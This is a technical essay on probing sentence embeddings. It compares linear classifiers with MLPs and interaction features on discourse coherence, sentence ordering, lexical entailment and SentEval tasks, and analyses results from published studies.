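Adding the signed difference x1 − x2 gives a linear classifier no new function, because v·(x1 − x2) = v·x1 − v·x2. The classifier could already compute this by putting weights v on the first sentence's vector and −v on the second's. Elementwise products and absolute differences do add new functions, because they cannot be split into a separate term for each sentence. The products add up to the dot product, a standard measure of similarity between vectors. Logistic regression can also weight each product separately, so it can learn which kinds of similarity matter for the task.

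Signed differences can still affect training. Mou, Men and colleagues (2015), in *Natural Language Inference by Tree-Based Convolution and Heuristic Matching*, point out that the difference adds no capacity, but it improved accuracy in their experiments. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Test accuracy was 79.3% with concatenation alone. Adding the difference raised it to 81.6%, the product to 80.7%, and both to 82.1%. On the validation set, adding the difference raised accuracy by only 0.9 points.

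Mou and colleagues attribute the gain from adding the difference to optimisation, but their penalty on large weights may also have contributed. When the classifier has only the two vectors, the squared penalty for the rule v·(x1 − x2) is 2|v|². If it also has the difference, it can spread the weights across all three blocks, which reduces the penalty to a third of that. The effect may not be the same with frozen embeddings, because Mou and colleagues trained the encoder together with the classifier.

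### Ordering sentences without comparing them

Linear classifiers still beat chance on Binary Sentence Ordering, because some sentences seem to belong early or late in a text, whatever sentence is next to them. A sentence that begins "These functions include" probably follows another sentence, while one that introduces a person by full name and profession probably comes near the start.

If each pair is equally likely to appear in either order, swapping the sentences and flipping the label produces an equally likely item. The two sentences should therefore have opposite weights, so the best linear score has the form w·x1 − w·x2. The classifier gives each sentence a separate "earliness" score, w·x, and predicts that the higher-scoring sentence comes first. It never checks whether a phrase such as "these functions" in one sentence refers to anything in the other.

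All the Ordering scores in DiscoEval come from rules of this kind. BERT-Large's embeddings scored above the native speaker on the Wikipedia pairs with such a rule, so a high score does not show that the embeddings capture how one sentence refers to another.

Element-wise products and absolute differences would not help a linear classifier here because they stay the same when the sentences swap places. Detecting a backward reference would require products of different entries, such as one that records "introduces functions" in the first sentence and another that records "refers back to functions" in the second. A bilinear probe could use these products because it has a weight for every such pair of entries.

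A linear classifier can also partly solve Sentence Position by adding up a separate score for each sentence. Including the other four sentences raised the baseline's score by 4.1 points, and Chen and colleagues correctly conclude from this that the context helps. But the linear classifier cannot have compared the moved sentence with its context.

The other sentences also provide clues. The second slot of the input holds the original second sentence if the moved sentence was originally first, and the opening sentence otherwise. A classifier that recognises opening sentences can therefore use the second slot alone to determine whether the answer is "first". Similarly, the last slot holds the original fifth sentence unless the fifth sentence was moved.

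Single-sentence clues should be strongest in texts with a clear beginning and end. BERT-Large scored 63.4% on five-sentence stories, compared with 50.7% on the openings of Wikipedia articles and 47.3% on those of scientific abstracts. These scores fit that expectation, although the three kinds of text also differ in other ways.

### Fifteen products or 2,000 hidden units

Chen and colleagues could have kept a linear classifier for Discourse Coherence by adding the element-wise products of all pairs of embeddings to its input. They decided against this to keep the input small enough for the classifier to be "learnable given fixed sentence embeddings and limited training data".

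Six sentences form 15 pairs, so adding the products would increase the input from six vectors to 21, making it 3.5 times as long. For BERT-Large, a linear classifier would then need 21 × 1,024 = 21,504 weights per output. The hidden layer has 12.3 million weights for the same embeddings, which is 571 times as many, and the ratio is the same for the baseline encoder.

Products of the vectors' entries would carry relevant information. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem about class means to classifiers that use such products. If the classes have the same means and the same average product for every pair of entries, a classifier that uses products of two entries cannot beat one that ignores its input. So products help only where their averages differ between the classes.

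In Discourse Coherence, the similarities between sentence embeddings should differ between coherent and incoherent items, because neighbouring sentences from one article tend to have similar embeddings and an intruder weakens that similarity. Of the 15 pairs of sentences, the six between middle sentences include the intruder in half of the incoherent items. The eight pairs that join a middle sentence to the first or last one include it in a quarter, and the pair of first and last sentences never includes it.

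An even smaller input might work, consisting of the six embeddings and the sum of all 15 products. That sum is a single vector equal to ½[(x1 + … + x6)² − x1² − … − x6²], with each square taken entry by entry. With BERT-Large, the classifier would have 7,168 weights. In a six-sentence version of the topic example, the sum is 15 when all the topics match and 5 when one differs, so a cut-off of 10 separates the two cases. The drawback is that every pair of sentences gets the same weight.

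Chen and colleagues' stated concern about limited data is a stronger argument against the hidden layer than against element-wise products, and they report no experiment with products on this task. There are still reasonable arguments for the hidden layer. It can learn comparisons between different entries, which the products leave out. The number of weights is also only a rough guide to how much data a classifier needs, and even a linear classifier with 21,504 weights could memorise 10,000 training items.

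### A precedent from word pairs

Researchers had already debated this problem in work on lexical entailment, which includes deciding whether one word names a category that contains the other, as "animal" does for "cat". A common method was to concatenate the two word vectors and train a linear classifier.

In 2015, Levy and colleagues argued that such a classifier learns that "animal" is a typical category word, not that a cat is an animal, and so it also predicts that a sofa is an animal. They tested concatenation and signed differences on five datasets and concluded that both methods failed. Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, restate the argument by writing the score as Ĥ·H + ŵ·w, in which each term depends on only one of the two words. Here H is the vector of the possible category word, w is the vector of the other word, and Ĥ and ŵ are the learned weights.

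An additive score fails because of the classifier. The algebra therefore does not support another suggestion that Roller and Erk attribute to Levy and colleagues, that word vectors of this kind might be the wrong tool for the task.

Roller and Erk accepted the algebra but thought the account was incomplete, since it did not explain why concatenation did so well in other studies. They examined the learned weights Ĥ and found that the closest words were mostly not from the training data, so the classifier was not just memorising which words were categories. The closest contexts were phrases like "animals such as" and "animals including", which showed that the classifier had learned to recognise words that people use to introduce examples. This is a property of a single word, but the classifier can recognise it in words outside the training set.

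They then built a model that kept this detector and added a direct measure of similarity between the two words. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of true pairs it finds. Compared with concatenation, the model raised F1 from .794 to .901 on the LEDS dataset, from .218 to .260 on a medical dataset, and from .612 to .631 on BLESS, a set of pairs built around 200 concrete nouns. In their development tests, removing the similarity feature lowered F1 by .099 on LEDS and .061 on BLESS.

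The concatenation score on LEDS is surprisingly high. Always answering "yes" would give an F1 of .667. Roller and Erk describe the negative pairs as a random shuffle of the positive ones, so the same words appear in both classes. If the shuffle kept category words in the category slot, the class means would be equal and logistic regression would have nothing to learn. Some single words must still have predicted the class, perhaps because the shuffle moved some category words into the other slot.

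Vu and Shwartz (2018), in *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment*, tested interaction features by adding element-wise products or squared differences to the usual inputs of linear and nonlinear classifiers that predicted the relation between two words. They split the data in three ways: at random, with no words shared between the training and test sets, and with test words from a new subject area. The table gives F1 as a percentage for the best input of each kind.

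| Dataset and split | Linear | Linear with interactions | Nonlinear | Nonlinear with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROOT09, random | 65.9 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| ROOT09, no shared words | 66.0 | 77.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| BLESS, random | 83.8 | 89.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 |
| BLESS, no shared words | 70.6 | 74.5 | 63.0 | 73.8 |
| BLESS, new subject area | 69.9 | 77.0 | 78.7 | 81.5 |

Interaction features helped linear classifiers most on ROOT09, which includes mismatched pairs of category words and members so that recognising a typical category word is not enough. With a random split, the linear classifier scored 65.9 without interaction features, slightly less than the 68.5 it scored from the second word alone. Adding the features closed most of its gap with the nonlinear classifier. Gains on other datasets were sometimes small, such as 0.1 points with a random split on EVALution, which has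 a richer set of relations.

The BLESS result with no shared words is relevant to Chen and colleagues' choice. An MLP on concatenated vectors scored 63.0 there, well below the linear classifier's 70.6. The MLP could represent a comparison between the words but did not learn one that worked for new words. With the product as an extra input, it reached 73.8. When training data are limited, supplying the comparison as an input can work better than adding a hidden layer and relying on training to find it. This is only indirect evidence that products would have worked for Discourse Coherence, which involves six sentences instead of two words.

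Vu and Shwartz also found that a classifier without the products labelled "good" as an attribute of "cloak", apparently because "good" is an adjective, but correctly called the pair unrelated once the products were added. In BLESS, unrelated pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.141, while the averages for the real relations ranged from 0.279 to 0.426. The products therefore seem to have helped mainly by showing whether two words were related at all, a comparison about as coarse as checking whether six sentences share a topic.

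## Discourse tests after DiscoEval: where the comparison takes place

Element-wise products help a linear classifier because they perform part of the comparison between two sentences before the classifier starts. The comparison can also happen inside the encoder, if it processes the sentences together instead of one at a time. Two sentences can be compared in the encoder, in the input features or in the classifier's hidden layer. A linear classifier on the concatenated vectors of separately encoded sentences compares them in none of these places. Later discourse tests differ in where the comparison happens, and a reader who doesn't know where it happens in each test can learn little from the scores.

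### An encoder that reads pairs

Iter and colleagues started from the weights of BERT-Base and trained an encoder called CONPONO to recognise which text belongs at a given distance k from another text. At each training step they took an anchor of a few consecutive sentences and 32 candidate texts. One candidate stood at distance k from the anchor, three came from elsewhere in the same document, and 28 came from other documents.

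The encoder reads the anchor alone, which gives a vector c, and then reads the anchor and a candidate together, which gives a vector t. The candidate's plausibility at distance k is

f = exp(tᵀW_k c)

where W_k is a matrix of weights learned for that distance. The loss is −log(f of the correct candidate / sum of f over all 32), so it falls as the correct candidate's share of the total rises. The three candidates from the same document make it harder to succeed by recognising the topic alone. After training, Iter and colleagues discarded the W_k matrices and kept the encoder.

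They then froze the encoder and tested it with DiscoEval's classifiers, but changed its input. For Discourse Coherence, they split the six sentences into pairs, encoded each pair as one text and concatenated the three resulting vectors. The table compares their accuracies with those of BERT-Base from 2019. They mention no change to the procedure for the explicit and implicit relation tasks, so the entries for those tasks are based on the assumption that CONPONO read each sentence separately, as in DiscoEval.

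| Task | What CONPONO read at once | BERT-Base | CONPONO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | a pair of sentences | 58.9 | 72.9 | 14.0 |
| Ordering | both sentences | 68.5 | 76.8 | 8.3 |
| Position | the moved sentence and one other | 53.1 | 60.7 | 7.6 |
| Tree | all the sentences in one part | 58.8 | 63.1 | 4.3 |
| Implicit | one sentence | 42.4 | 44.9 | 2.5 |
| Explicit | one sentence | 41.9 | 42.9 | 1.0 |
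| Section | one sentence | 80.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 |

The gains are largest when the encoder processes the sentences together. Ordering and Position still use a linear classifier, but it can now use the encoder's comparison of the sentences.

The same would be true of Discourse Coherence. If the pairs are sentences 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, an intruder always shares its pair with an original sentence, so every incoherent item has exactly one mismatched pair. Suppose each pair's vector records the product of the two topics, which are +1 or −1 as in the earlier example. The three products add up to 3 for a coherent passage and 1 for an incoherent one, so a linear classifier can separate them. Iter and colleagues do not report a linear score for this task.

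Processing sentences in pairs also misses links between sentences in different pairs. In the lighthouse passage, "it" in the fifth sentence refers to the lamp room in the fourth. These sentences fall into different pairs, so the encoder never processes them together and can't detect that the harbour sentence has broken the link. It can only detect that the harbour sentence fits badly with the one about the keepers carrying oil.

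### What a gain under an unchanged classifier shows

If adding a hidden layer to the classifier raises the score on the same vectors, those vectors already contained information that the linear classifier could not use. A higher score from a new encoder with the same classifier shows only that the new vectors make the answer easier for that classifier to find, since the old vectors may have contained the information too.

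CONPONO's gain cannot come from a larger classifier. Its three vectors of 768 numbers give the classifier 2,304 inputs, half as many as BERT-Base's six vectors, so a hidden layer of 2,000 units has about 4.6 million weights instead of 9.2 million. But CONPONO's vectors describe pairs of sentences, so its 72.9% score doesn't measure what an embedding of a single sentence contains.

The 14-point gain also mixes two changes, because Iter and colleagues copied BERT-Base's score from the 2019 paper, where the encoder read each sentence alone. Their other versions help to separate the new training from the joint reading:

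| Encoder | Wikipedia | Ubuntu chats | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large, 2019 | 65.1 | 54.2 | 59.6 |
| CONPONO, isolated | 71.6 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
| CONPONO, uni-encoder | 86.0 | 57.9 | 72.0 |
| BERT-Base trained on order | 88.8 | 56.4 | 71.9 |
| CONPONO | 89.2 | 56.4 | 72.9 |

The isolated version encoded the anchor and the candidate separately during training. The uni-encoder always encoded them together and had no separate vector for the anchor. The 8.8-point gap between the two versions is the best evidence that joint encoding matters. Iter and colleagues do not say whether the isolated version was given single sentences or pairs in the test, so the gap may come from training, testing, or both.

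CONPONO's training objective seems to matter much less on this task. A BERT-Base model that Iter and colleagues trained further on the simpler task of judging whether two passages were in the right order scored within a point of CONPONO. The difference may be even smaller, because that model's two domain scores average 72.6, not the 71.9 given in the main results. CONPONO's lead over the same model was larger on Position (7.0 points) and Ordering (4.8 points).

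Iter and colleagues do not report a Discourse Coherence score for plain BERT-Base when it encodes the two texts in each pair together. That score would be useful because BERT was trained to judge whether two passages belong together, which is almost the same as what Discourse Coherence tests for each pair. BERT-Base might therefore have done well with joint encoding alone. Iter and colleagues did test RoBERTa-Base, a similar model trained without this task, and it scored 58.4%. They do not specify whether it encoded the pairs jointly. If it did, joint encoding is not enough by itself, and the encoder also has to learn to compare the two texts.

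Even a small CONPONO, with two layers and 128-dimensional vectors, scored 78.1% on the Wikipedia passages, 13 points more than BERT-Large had scored when it encoded each sentence separately.

A model can score better by reading sentences jointly and still may not compare them deeply. Iter and colleagues looked at the Wikipedia ordering items that either CONPONO or BERT-Base got right, but not both. Compared with the training data, words such as "but" and "although" were 15% more common in the items that only CONPONO got right and 11% more common in those that only BERT-Base got right. They conclude that both models rely heavily on these words.

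### Sentences encoded separately again

Two benchmarks from 2022 went back to encoding the six sentences separately. The seven encoders in *Evaluation Benchmarks for Spanish Sentence Representations* scored between 55.2% and 63.5% on Discourse Coherence with DiscoEval's classifiers, about the same range as the English encoders in 2019.

Meadows, Zhou and Freitas (2022), in *PhysNLU*, built similar tasks from Wikipedia articles about physics. All seven of their encoders scored between 50.5% and 53.4% on Discourse Coherence. CONPONO scored highest, but it had reached 72.9% on DiscoEval when it read pairs. The physics passages may be harder, since every intruder comes from another physics article. But the same encoders could do other tasks. MegatronBERT, a larger relative of BERT, scored 76.2% on ordering two sentences and 52.9% on coherence.

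A linear classifier would produce this pattern, because single sentences offer clues to order but almost none to coherence. This explanation is a guess, because Meadows and colleagues do not say what kind of classifier they used. They also mention "finetuning", which could mean that they trained the encoder too. That would not weaken the explanation, because a linear final layer would still give an additive score.

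With about 10,500 test items, the standard error is roughly half a point, so 53.4% is clearly above chance. The score is still low, and a shortage of training data is unlikely to be the cause, because the dataset has 35,000 passages, several times the size of DiscoEval's.

### Three hidden units on scientific abstracts

A larger classifier can also make an encoder look worse. In *Do Sentence Embeddings Capture Discourse Properties of Sentences from Scientific Abstracts?*, Huber, Memmadi and colleagues (2020) ran every test with both logistic regression and an MLP with one hidden layer of three units. They used logistic regression because it suits small datasets like theirs, and the MLP because the properties might not be linearly separable.

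Their tasks concern the clauses within one sentence. In "swapped", the classifier detects whether two neighbouring clauses have changed places. In "scrambled", it detects whether a clause from another document has replaced one of the originals. One of the remaining two tasks is to detect whether the sentence contains a logical relation between clauses, such as a purpose, and the other is to identify which of three relations it contains, if any. Each cell gives the mean accuracy over five train-and-test splits, for logistic regression and then for the MLP.

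| Encoder | Swapped | Scrambled | Any relation | Which relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 51.0 / 50.9 | 51.9 / 52.1 | 73.8 / 71.5 | 61.3 / 51.8 |
| Google USE | 63.3 / 60.8 | 59.8 / 57.3 | 71.0 / 66.6 | 50.1 / 45.7 |
| BERT, uncased | 76.5 / 67.7 | 77.5 / 64.3 | 75.0 / 68.5 | 59.8 / 28.2 |
| BERT, cased | 77.3 / 67.9 | 76.3 / 54.4 | 74.8 / 52.6 | 55.7 / 25.9 |
| SciBERT, uncased | 77.7 / 68.5 | 79.8 / 65.8 | 78.0 / 74.1 | 60.2 / 37.2 |
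| SciBERT, cased | 79.6 / 70.1 | 79.5 / 64.6 | 76.8 / 68.7 | 59.2 / 33.8 |

Chance is 25% in the last column and 50% in the others. Google USE is a sentence encoder from 2018, and SciBERT is a BERT model trained on scientific papers. Logistic regression did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, often by ten points or more.

The MLP had enough capacity to match logistic regression on the first three tasks. One hidden unit can copy any yes-or-no decision that logistic regression makes, because it can compute the same weighted sum and the output can apply the same cut-off. But training failed to find the weights. Huber and colleagues suggest that the cause is a lack of data, and they had only 1,432 to 6,818 sentences per task.

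Their second set of scores suggests that training was also unreliable. For a separate test on a tenth of the data, they kept only the best model. On "swapped" with cased BERT, the MLP then scored 78.2%, ten points above its own average and ahead of logistic regression's 73.3%. On the two relation tasks with the same encoder, it scored exactly 50% and 25%, the scores a classifier gets by giving every sentence the same answer. Someone using only the MLP might have concluded from its 54.4% on "scrambled" that cased BERT's vectors contain almost no information about a foreign clause, but logistic regression scored 76.3% on the same vectors.

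Logistic regression can succeed on these coherence tasks because BERT processes all the clauses together. With averaged word vectors, swapping two clauses does not change the average, so the original and altered sentences have identical vectors. Because no classifier of any size could tell them apart, a score at chance here is evidence about the encoder.

The high scores are weaker evidence about coherence. As Huber and colleagues point out, a swap can leave a sentence starting with "and", so BERT's vectors may reveal bad grammar rather than incoherence.

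### Whole passages and very small tests

In *Probing of pretrained multilingual models on the knowledge of discourse*, Godunova and Voloshina (2024) moved the comparison between sentences entirely into the encoder by giving frozen models the whole passage at once and training logistic regression on a single vector. On English Discourse Coherence, their four models scored 70.8%, 75.0%, 83.3% and 87.5%, compared with 52.0% for logistic regression on six separate vectors in 2019.

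These figures are much less certain than they look. All four are multiples of 1/24, which suggests a test set of 24 passages, although the paper lists 3,502 English examples for the task. A score of 21 out of 24 has a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 96%. In Turkish, one model scored 75% and the other three scored exactly 25%, which would fit a test set of four passages. The direction of the result agrees with the algebra, but the scores are too imprecise to estimate the size of the effect.

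Godunova and Voloshina also compare their 80% on Sentence Position with BERT-Large's 53.8% from 2019 and suggest that the position of the moved sentence may explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that their version is a yes-or-no question, where guessing would get 50%, while the original has five possible answers.

A study described as "probing" may still train the encoder. *Probing Multilingual Language Models for Discourse* (Kurfalı and Östling, 2021) gave the encoder both texts together and trained all its weights on each task. The scores measure how well the models learn discourse tasks and transfer them to other languages, but they don't directly measure what a small classifier could find in the encoder's vectors before this training.

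### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Modern language models normally read a whole text at once, so recent probes mostly look for a comparison that the model has already made. In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on naming which of 17 relations connects two pieces of text, across 13 languages. They used the models' attention scores, which set how much each word draws on each earlier word. For every attention head, they took the highest score within the first piece, within the second, and between the two. The scores between the pieces act as interaction features that the model itself has computed.

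Their classifier was an MLP with 512 hidden units, so this design allows a comparison in all three places. The best probe, on the model Aya-23-35B, reached 58.2%, and it still reached 53.7% when its only input was the attention between the two pieces. An earlier system trained specifically for the task scored 47.9% with one model for all the data and 65.7% with a separate model for each dataset. Eichin and colleagues did not also run a linear probe, so their results do not show how much the hidden layer contributed.

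Linear probes are still in use. *When Context Misleads* (2026) trained them on a Dutch version of GPT-2 to distinguish four kinds of coherent and incoherent context, and concluded that the models "keep track of the discourse quite well". *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) applied logistic regression to a language model's vectors for tweets before and after training the model to detect arguments with unstated parts, to measure how the probe's score changed. This is a sensible use of a simple probe because the classifier stays the same, but a lower score after training could still mean that the information has become harder to extract rather than lost.

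Discourse can be tested without a trained classifier. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) compared collections of texts using the internal states of Qwen3.5-27B, a language model, as it processed them. The internal states differed more as the sentences were shuffled more, even though shuffling leaves the word counts unchanged. These states also separated coherent from incoherent collections better than the model's next-word predictions did.

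Many researchers now question the model in words instead of examining its vectors. *BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025) tested reasoning models this way on 52 datasets. The models were strong at arithmetic with dates and times but struggled to classify the relations between pieces of text. The strongest model tested, GPT-5-mini, is now more than a year old, so current models may not share this weakness.

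Prompting removes the choice of classifier, but the score still depends on what the prompt includes. When Li and Carenini asked GPT-5-mini which function "otherwise" served in a sentence, it was right 35.5% of the time if the prompt only listed the names of the possible answers, and 71.8% if it also included a definition and an example of each. In *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (2026), four worked examples raised GPT-5.5's score for recognising acknowledgements in dialogue from about 0.55 to 0.78. The model's weights stayed the same in both cases, so the lower score alone would have underestimated what it could do.

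## Single-sentence tasks run with both classifiers

A hidden layer helps much less on single-sentence tasks than on Discourse Coherence. The probe receives only one vector, so it has nothing to compare it with, and the encoder could already combine the words when it produced that vector. In two studies that ran the same single-sentence tasks with both classifiers, the hidden layer added about three points on average in one and two in the other, compared with nine on Discourse Coherence. But the gains vary a lot between tasks and encoders, and they don't follow the difficulty of the task.

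### Ten tasks and one translation encoder

The tense task described earlier is one of ten that Conneau and colleagues built, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. They ran the tasks with logistic regression and with an MLP of 50, 100 or 200 sigmoid units, using validation data to choose the size for each task.

They single out BiLSTM-max, a recurrent network trained to translate English into French. It processes the sentence in both directions and, for each number in its internal state, keeps the highest value across all the words. The table gives its accuracy on nine of the tasks. The last column is the share of the linear classifier's errors that the MLP eliminated.

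| Task | What the classifier predicts | Linear | MLP | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | which of six ranges | 79.3 | 80.1 | 0.8 | 4% |
| Tree depth | levels in the grammatical tree, 5 to 12 | 45.7 | 51.7 | 6.0 | 11% |
| Top constituents | the sequence of main phrases, 20 classes | 80.5 | 81.9 | 1.4 | 7% |
| Swapped words | whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 71.2 | 73.7 | 2.5 | 9% |
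| Tense | past or present | 87.8 | 89.5 | 1.7 | 14% |
| Subject number | singular or plural | 88.1 | 90.3 | 2.2 | 18% |
| Object number | singular or plural | 86.3 | 89.1 | 2.8 | 20% |
| Odd word | whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | 69.9 | 73.2 | 3.3 | 11% |
| Clause order | whether two joined clauses have changed places | 71.8 | 75.4 | 3.6 | 13% |

The tenth task, word content, is to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contains. Conneau and colleagues report only logistic regression for it because it consistently outperformed the MLP. One likely reason is that the MLP compresses the sentence vector into at most 200 hidden units before distinguishing 1,000 words, with only about 100 training sentences for each. The task also suits a linear classifier. When a sentence is encoded as the average of its word vectors, the dot product of that average with a word's vector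 tends to be higher if the sentence contains the word. Logistic regression scored 91.6% on such averages.

One BiLSTM-max encoder was trained to reproduce its input sentence, so its vector should identify the words. But on the word content task, logistic regression found the right word only 17.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the same network before any training. Conneau and colleagues suspect that the trained vector stores words in a complex form that makes them hard for their classifier to extract. They don't report how accurately the encoder reproduced sentences, so it may have lost some of the words. If it reproduced them well, its vector did contain the words, and both kinds of probe missed most of them.

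### Do subtler tasks gain more?

Conneau and colleagues conclude from the small differences that a linear classifier can extract most linguistic properties. They note that the gains above three points are on the tree depth, odd word, and clause order tasks, which they describe as "arguably requiring the most nuanced linguistic knowledge".

The second claim depends on how one measures the gain. Tree depth has the most room for improvement, because the linear classifier gets more than half the items wrong. But when gain is measured as the share of errors removed, it is largest on subject and object number, which are not subtle properties.

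The gain from the hidden layer also depends on the encoder. Perone, Silveira and Paula (2018), in *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks*, tested 11 encoders on the same ten tasks, with logistic regression and a 50-unit MLP. These included three versions of ELMo, two of Google USE, InferSent, Skip-thought and several ways of averaging word vectors. The table gives each study's average gain from the hidden layer, in points.

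| Task | Conneau and colleagues, 24 encoders | Perone and colleagues, 11 encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Tree depth | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Sentence length | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| Top constituents | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Clause order | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Object number | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Odd word | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Subject number | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Swapped words | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Tense | 1.6 | 0.5 |

These averages omit the scores for an untrained convolutional encoder and a Word2Vec score on swapped words, because both look suspicious. The encoder's scores on all but one task are identical in Conneau and colleagues' two tables, which looks like a copying error. The Word2Vec score is discussed below.

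Tree depth is the only one of the three subtle tasks that stands out in both studies. The odd-word and clause-order tasks gained about as much as object number among Conneau and colleagues' encoders. In the second study, sentence length gained the most, though it requires only counting.

In Conneau and colleagues' data, the encoders fall into two groups by how much the hidden layer improved accuracy on sentence length. For the fifteen encoders trained to translate a sentence, reconstruct it or write out its parse tree, the linear classifier already scored at least 77%, and the hidden layer added two points or less. The hidden layer added between 2.9 and 11.8 points for the other nine, which were word averages, untrained networks, and encoders trained to predict the next sentence or to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 66.6% for an averaged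 word vector and from 66.2% to 73.3% for an untrained BiLSTM-max.

A plausible explanation is that an encoder whose output must be about as long as its input learns to store length in a form that is easy to use. A word average carries length only indirectly, in a form that a linear probe can't easily use. So the gain depends on how the encoder stores a property, and a surface property can be as hard for a linear probe to use as a subtle one.

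Tree depth seems to be a different case. The hidden layer helped most with the encoders trained to write out grammatical trees. For one of these, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 59.6%, a larger gain than on Discourse Coherence. Such an encoder has to record the tree's structure but not necessarily the number of levels, so the classifier may have to work that out. If so, part of the 13-point gain comes from the MLP's own computation on information the encoder holds.

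Another reason to doubt that odd-word detection measures nuanced knowledge is that BiLSTM-max with random weights scored 73.0% on it with a linear classifier, better than the same network trained to translate. Conneau and colleagues attribute this to something in the architecture. They also compared the untrained network's answers with people's and found that it labeled 83% of the sentences as modified, often for no visible reason.

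Small gains like those on tense are hard to establish even with large test sets. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared logistic regression with a 20-unit MLP on vectors from a multilingual BERT. On swapped words, the two classifiers differed by an average of 1.3 points, and 16,384 test sentences were too few to tell them apart reliably. On sentence length, the MLP led by two to three points, and about 3,000 test sentences were enough.

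### Word averages and the odd word

The algebra of concatenated sentences applies to word averages too. If a sentence has n words with vectors e1 to en, a linear classifier on their average computes

s = b + (w·e1 + w·e2 + … + w·en)/n

This score is also additive, so no term depends on whether two words fit together, which is a serious handicap on the odd-word task. In Conneau and colleagues' example, "a spoonful" replaces "a ploy" in a sentence about whether something was real, and "spoonful" is odd only because of the words around it. Conneau and colleagues also chose replacements that form word pairs of similar frequency with their neighbours, which removes some of the easier clues.

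The scores fit this account. Perone and colleagues tested averages of pretrained Word2Vec, fastText and GloVe vectors. All three scored between 49.3% and 49.8% with logistic regression, which is about chance, and between 54.2% and 55.2% with the MLP. Conneau and colleagues' word average rose from 50.3% with logistic regression to 54.2% with the MLP. Averaging therefore preserves some information about whether a word fits, though the linear scores alone would suggest that it preserves none. The MLP's scores are low enough that the remaining information must be either slight or hard to extract.

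ELMo's word vectors, by contrast, reflect the rest of the sentence, so even their average gives a linear classifier information it can use. The linear classifier scored between 56.8% and 58.2% on the odd-word task, and the MLP scored less than two points higher.

### An MLP that scored below chance

On swapped words, Perone and colleagues' Word2Vec average scored 50.4% with logistic regression and 40.9% with the MLP. A word average discards word order, so any classifier should score close to 50%. With 10,000 test sentences, the standard error is half a percentage point, which puts 40.9% about 18 standard errors below chance. A score that far below chance means the MLP found a real pattern but applied it in reverse, so the drop isn't clear evidence that a hidden layer does harm.

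Scores below chance can have a legitimate cause. For example, a simple word-frequency classifier scored 38.0% on the odd-word task from Conneau and colleagues, who never used the same replacement word in both the training and test sets. A word used as a replacement in training could therefore appear in the test set only as an original word, so a classifier that had learned to associate it with tampering would be misled.

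Nothing like this is evident for swapped words. The fastText and GloVe averages also ignore word order, and they scored 50.3% and 49.5% with the same MLP. The most likely explanation is a faulty run or a misprint, so this figure is poor evidence about hidden layers in general.

*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) reports a more ordinary case, in which an MLP with two hidden layers did worse than logistic regression on sparse vectors recording which words a text contains. Huber and colleagues' three-unit MLP, described earlier, also did worse than logistic regression almost everywhere.

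### Which encoder comes first?

Benchmark users care more about whether the choice of classifier changes the ranking of the encoders than about whether it raises every score by two points. Perone and colleagues ran nine tasks with both logistic regression and an MLP, and on eight of them the same encoder came first with either one. The exception was tense, where Skip-thought led ELMo by 0.5 points with logistic regression and trailed it by 0.3 with the MLP, both within sampling error.

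They also ran nine practical tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and the MLP added only about 0.4 points on average on these. Which layer of a model works best also seems to depend little on the classifier. *RuSentEval* (2021) describes the two classifiers' layer-by-layer results on Russian and English sentences as "pretty consistent".

Comparisons between lower-ranked encoders are less reliable. With the linear classifier, the untrained BiLSTM-max scored 3.1 points (about five standard errors) higher on the odd-word task than the one trained to translate into French. With the MLP, the two scored 73.3% and 73.2%. Learning to translate apparently made information about which words fit together harder for a linear classifier to extract, rather than erasing it.

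On clause order, the linear classifier instead underestimated the benefit of training on translation. The apparent gain was 2.7 points with the linear classifier and 7.1 with the MLP. On both tasks, the choice of probe changes how much translation seems to teach an encoder.

### Longer vectors and the linear classifier

*Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings* (Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych, 2019) criticises logistic regression mainly for favouring vectors with more dimensions. Each extra dimension gives a linear classifier another feature to weight, so the classes are more likely to be linearly separable. InferSent's developers had suggested this to explain why their encoder scored better with larger vectors. Encoders range from 300 dimensions for a typical word average to 4,096 for InferSent, so a ranking may partly reflect vector size.

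Eger and colleagues trained Word2Vec vectors of several lengths on Wikipedia, averaged them and ran logistic regression on six practical tasks. Scores rose with vector length, but with diminishing gains. The encoders Google USE and Sent2Vec had little or no advantage over averaged vectors of the same length.

They did not repeat the experiment with an MLP, so it doesn't show that a hidden layer would remove the bias. Perone and colleagues' scores offer a rough test. If logistic regression puts short vectors at a disadvantage, they should gain more than long ones from a hidden layer. Excluding the swapped-words task, the three 300-dimensional word-vector averages gained between 3.6 and 4.0 points per task, while the five encoders with more than 3,000 dimensions gained between 1.3 and 2.0.

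This fits the argument, but the short vectors are also the simplest ones, and much of their gain comes from sentence length alone. The two versions of Google USE, both with 512 numbers, gained only 0.8 and 2.0 points. ELMo allows a fairer comparison, because Perone and colleagues tested both the top layer of one model, with 1,024 numbers, and all its layers together, with 3,072. The shorter vector gained 2.3 points and the longer one 2.0. Vector length probably matters, but much less than the raw comparison suggests.

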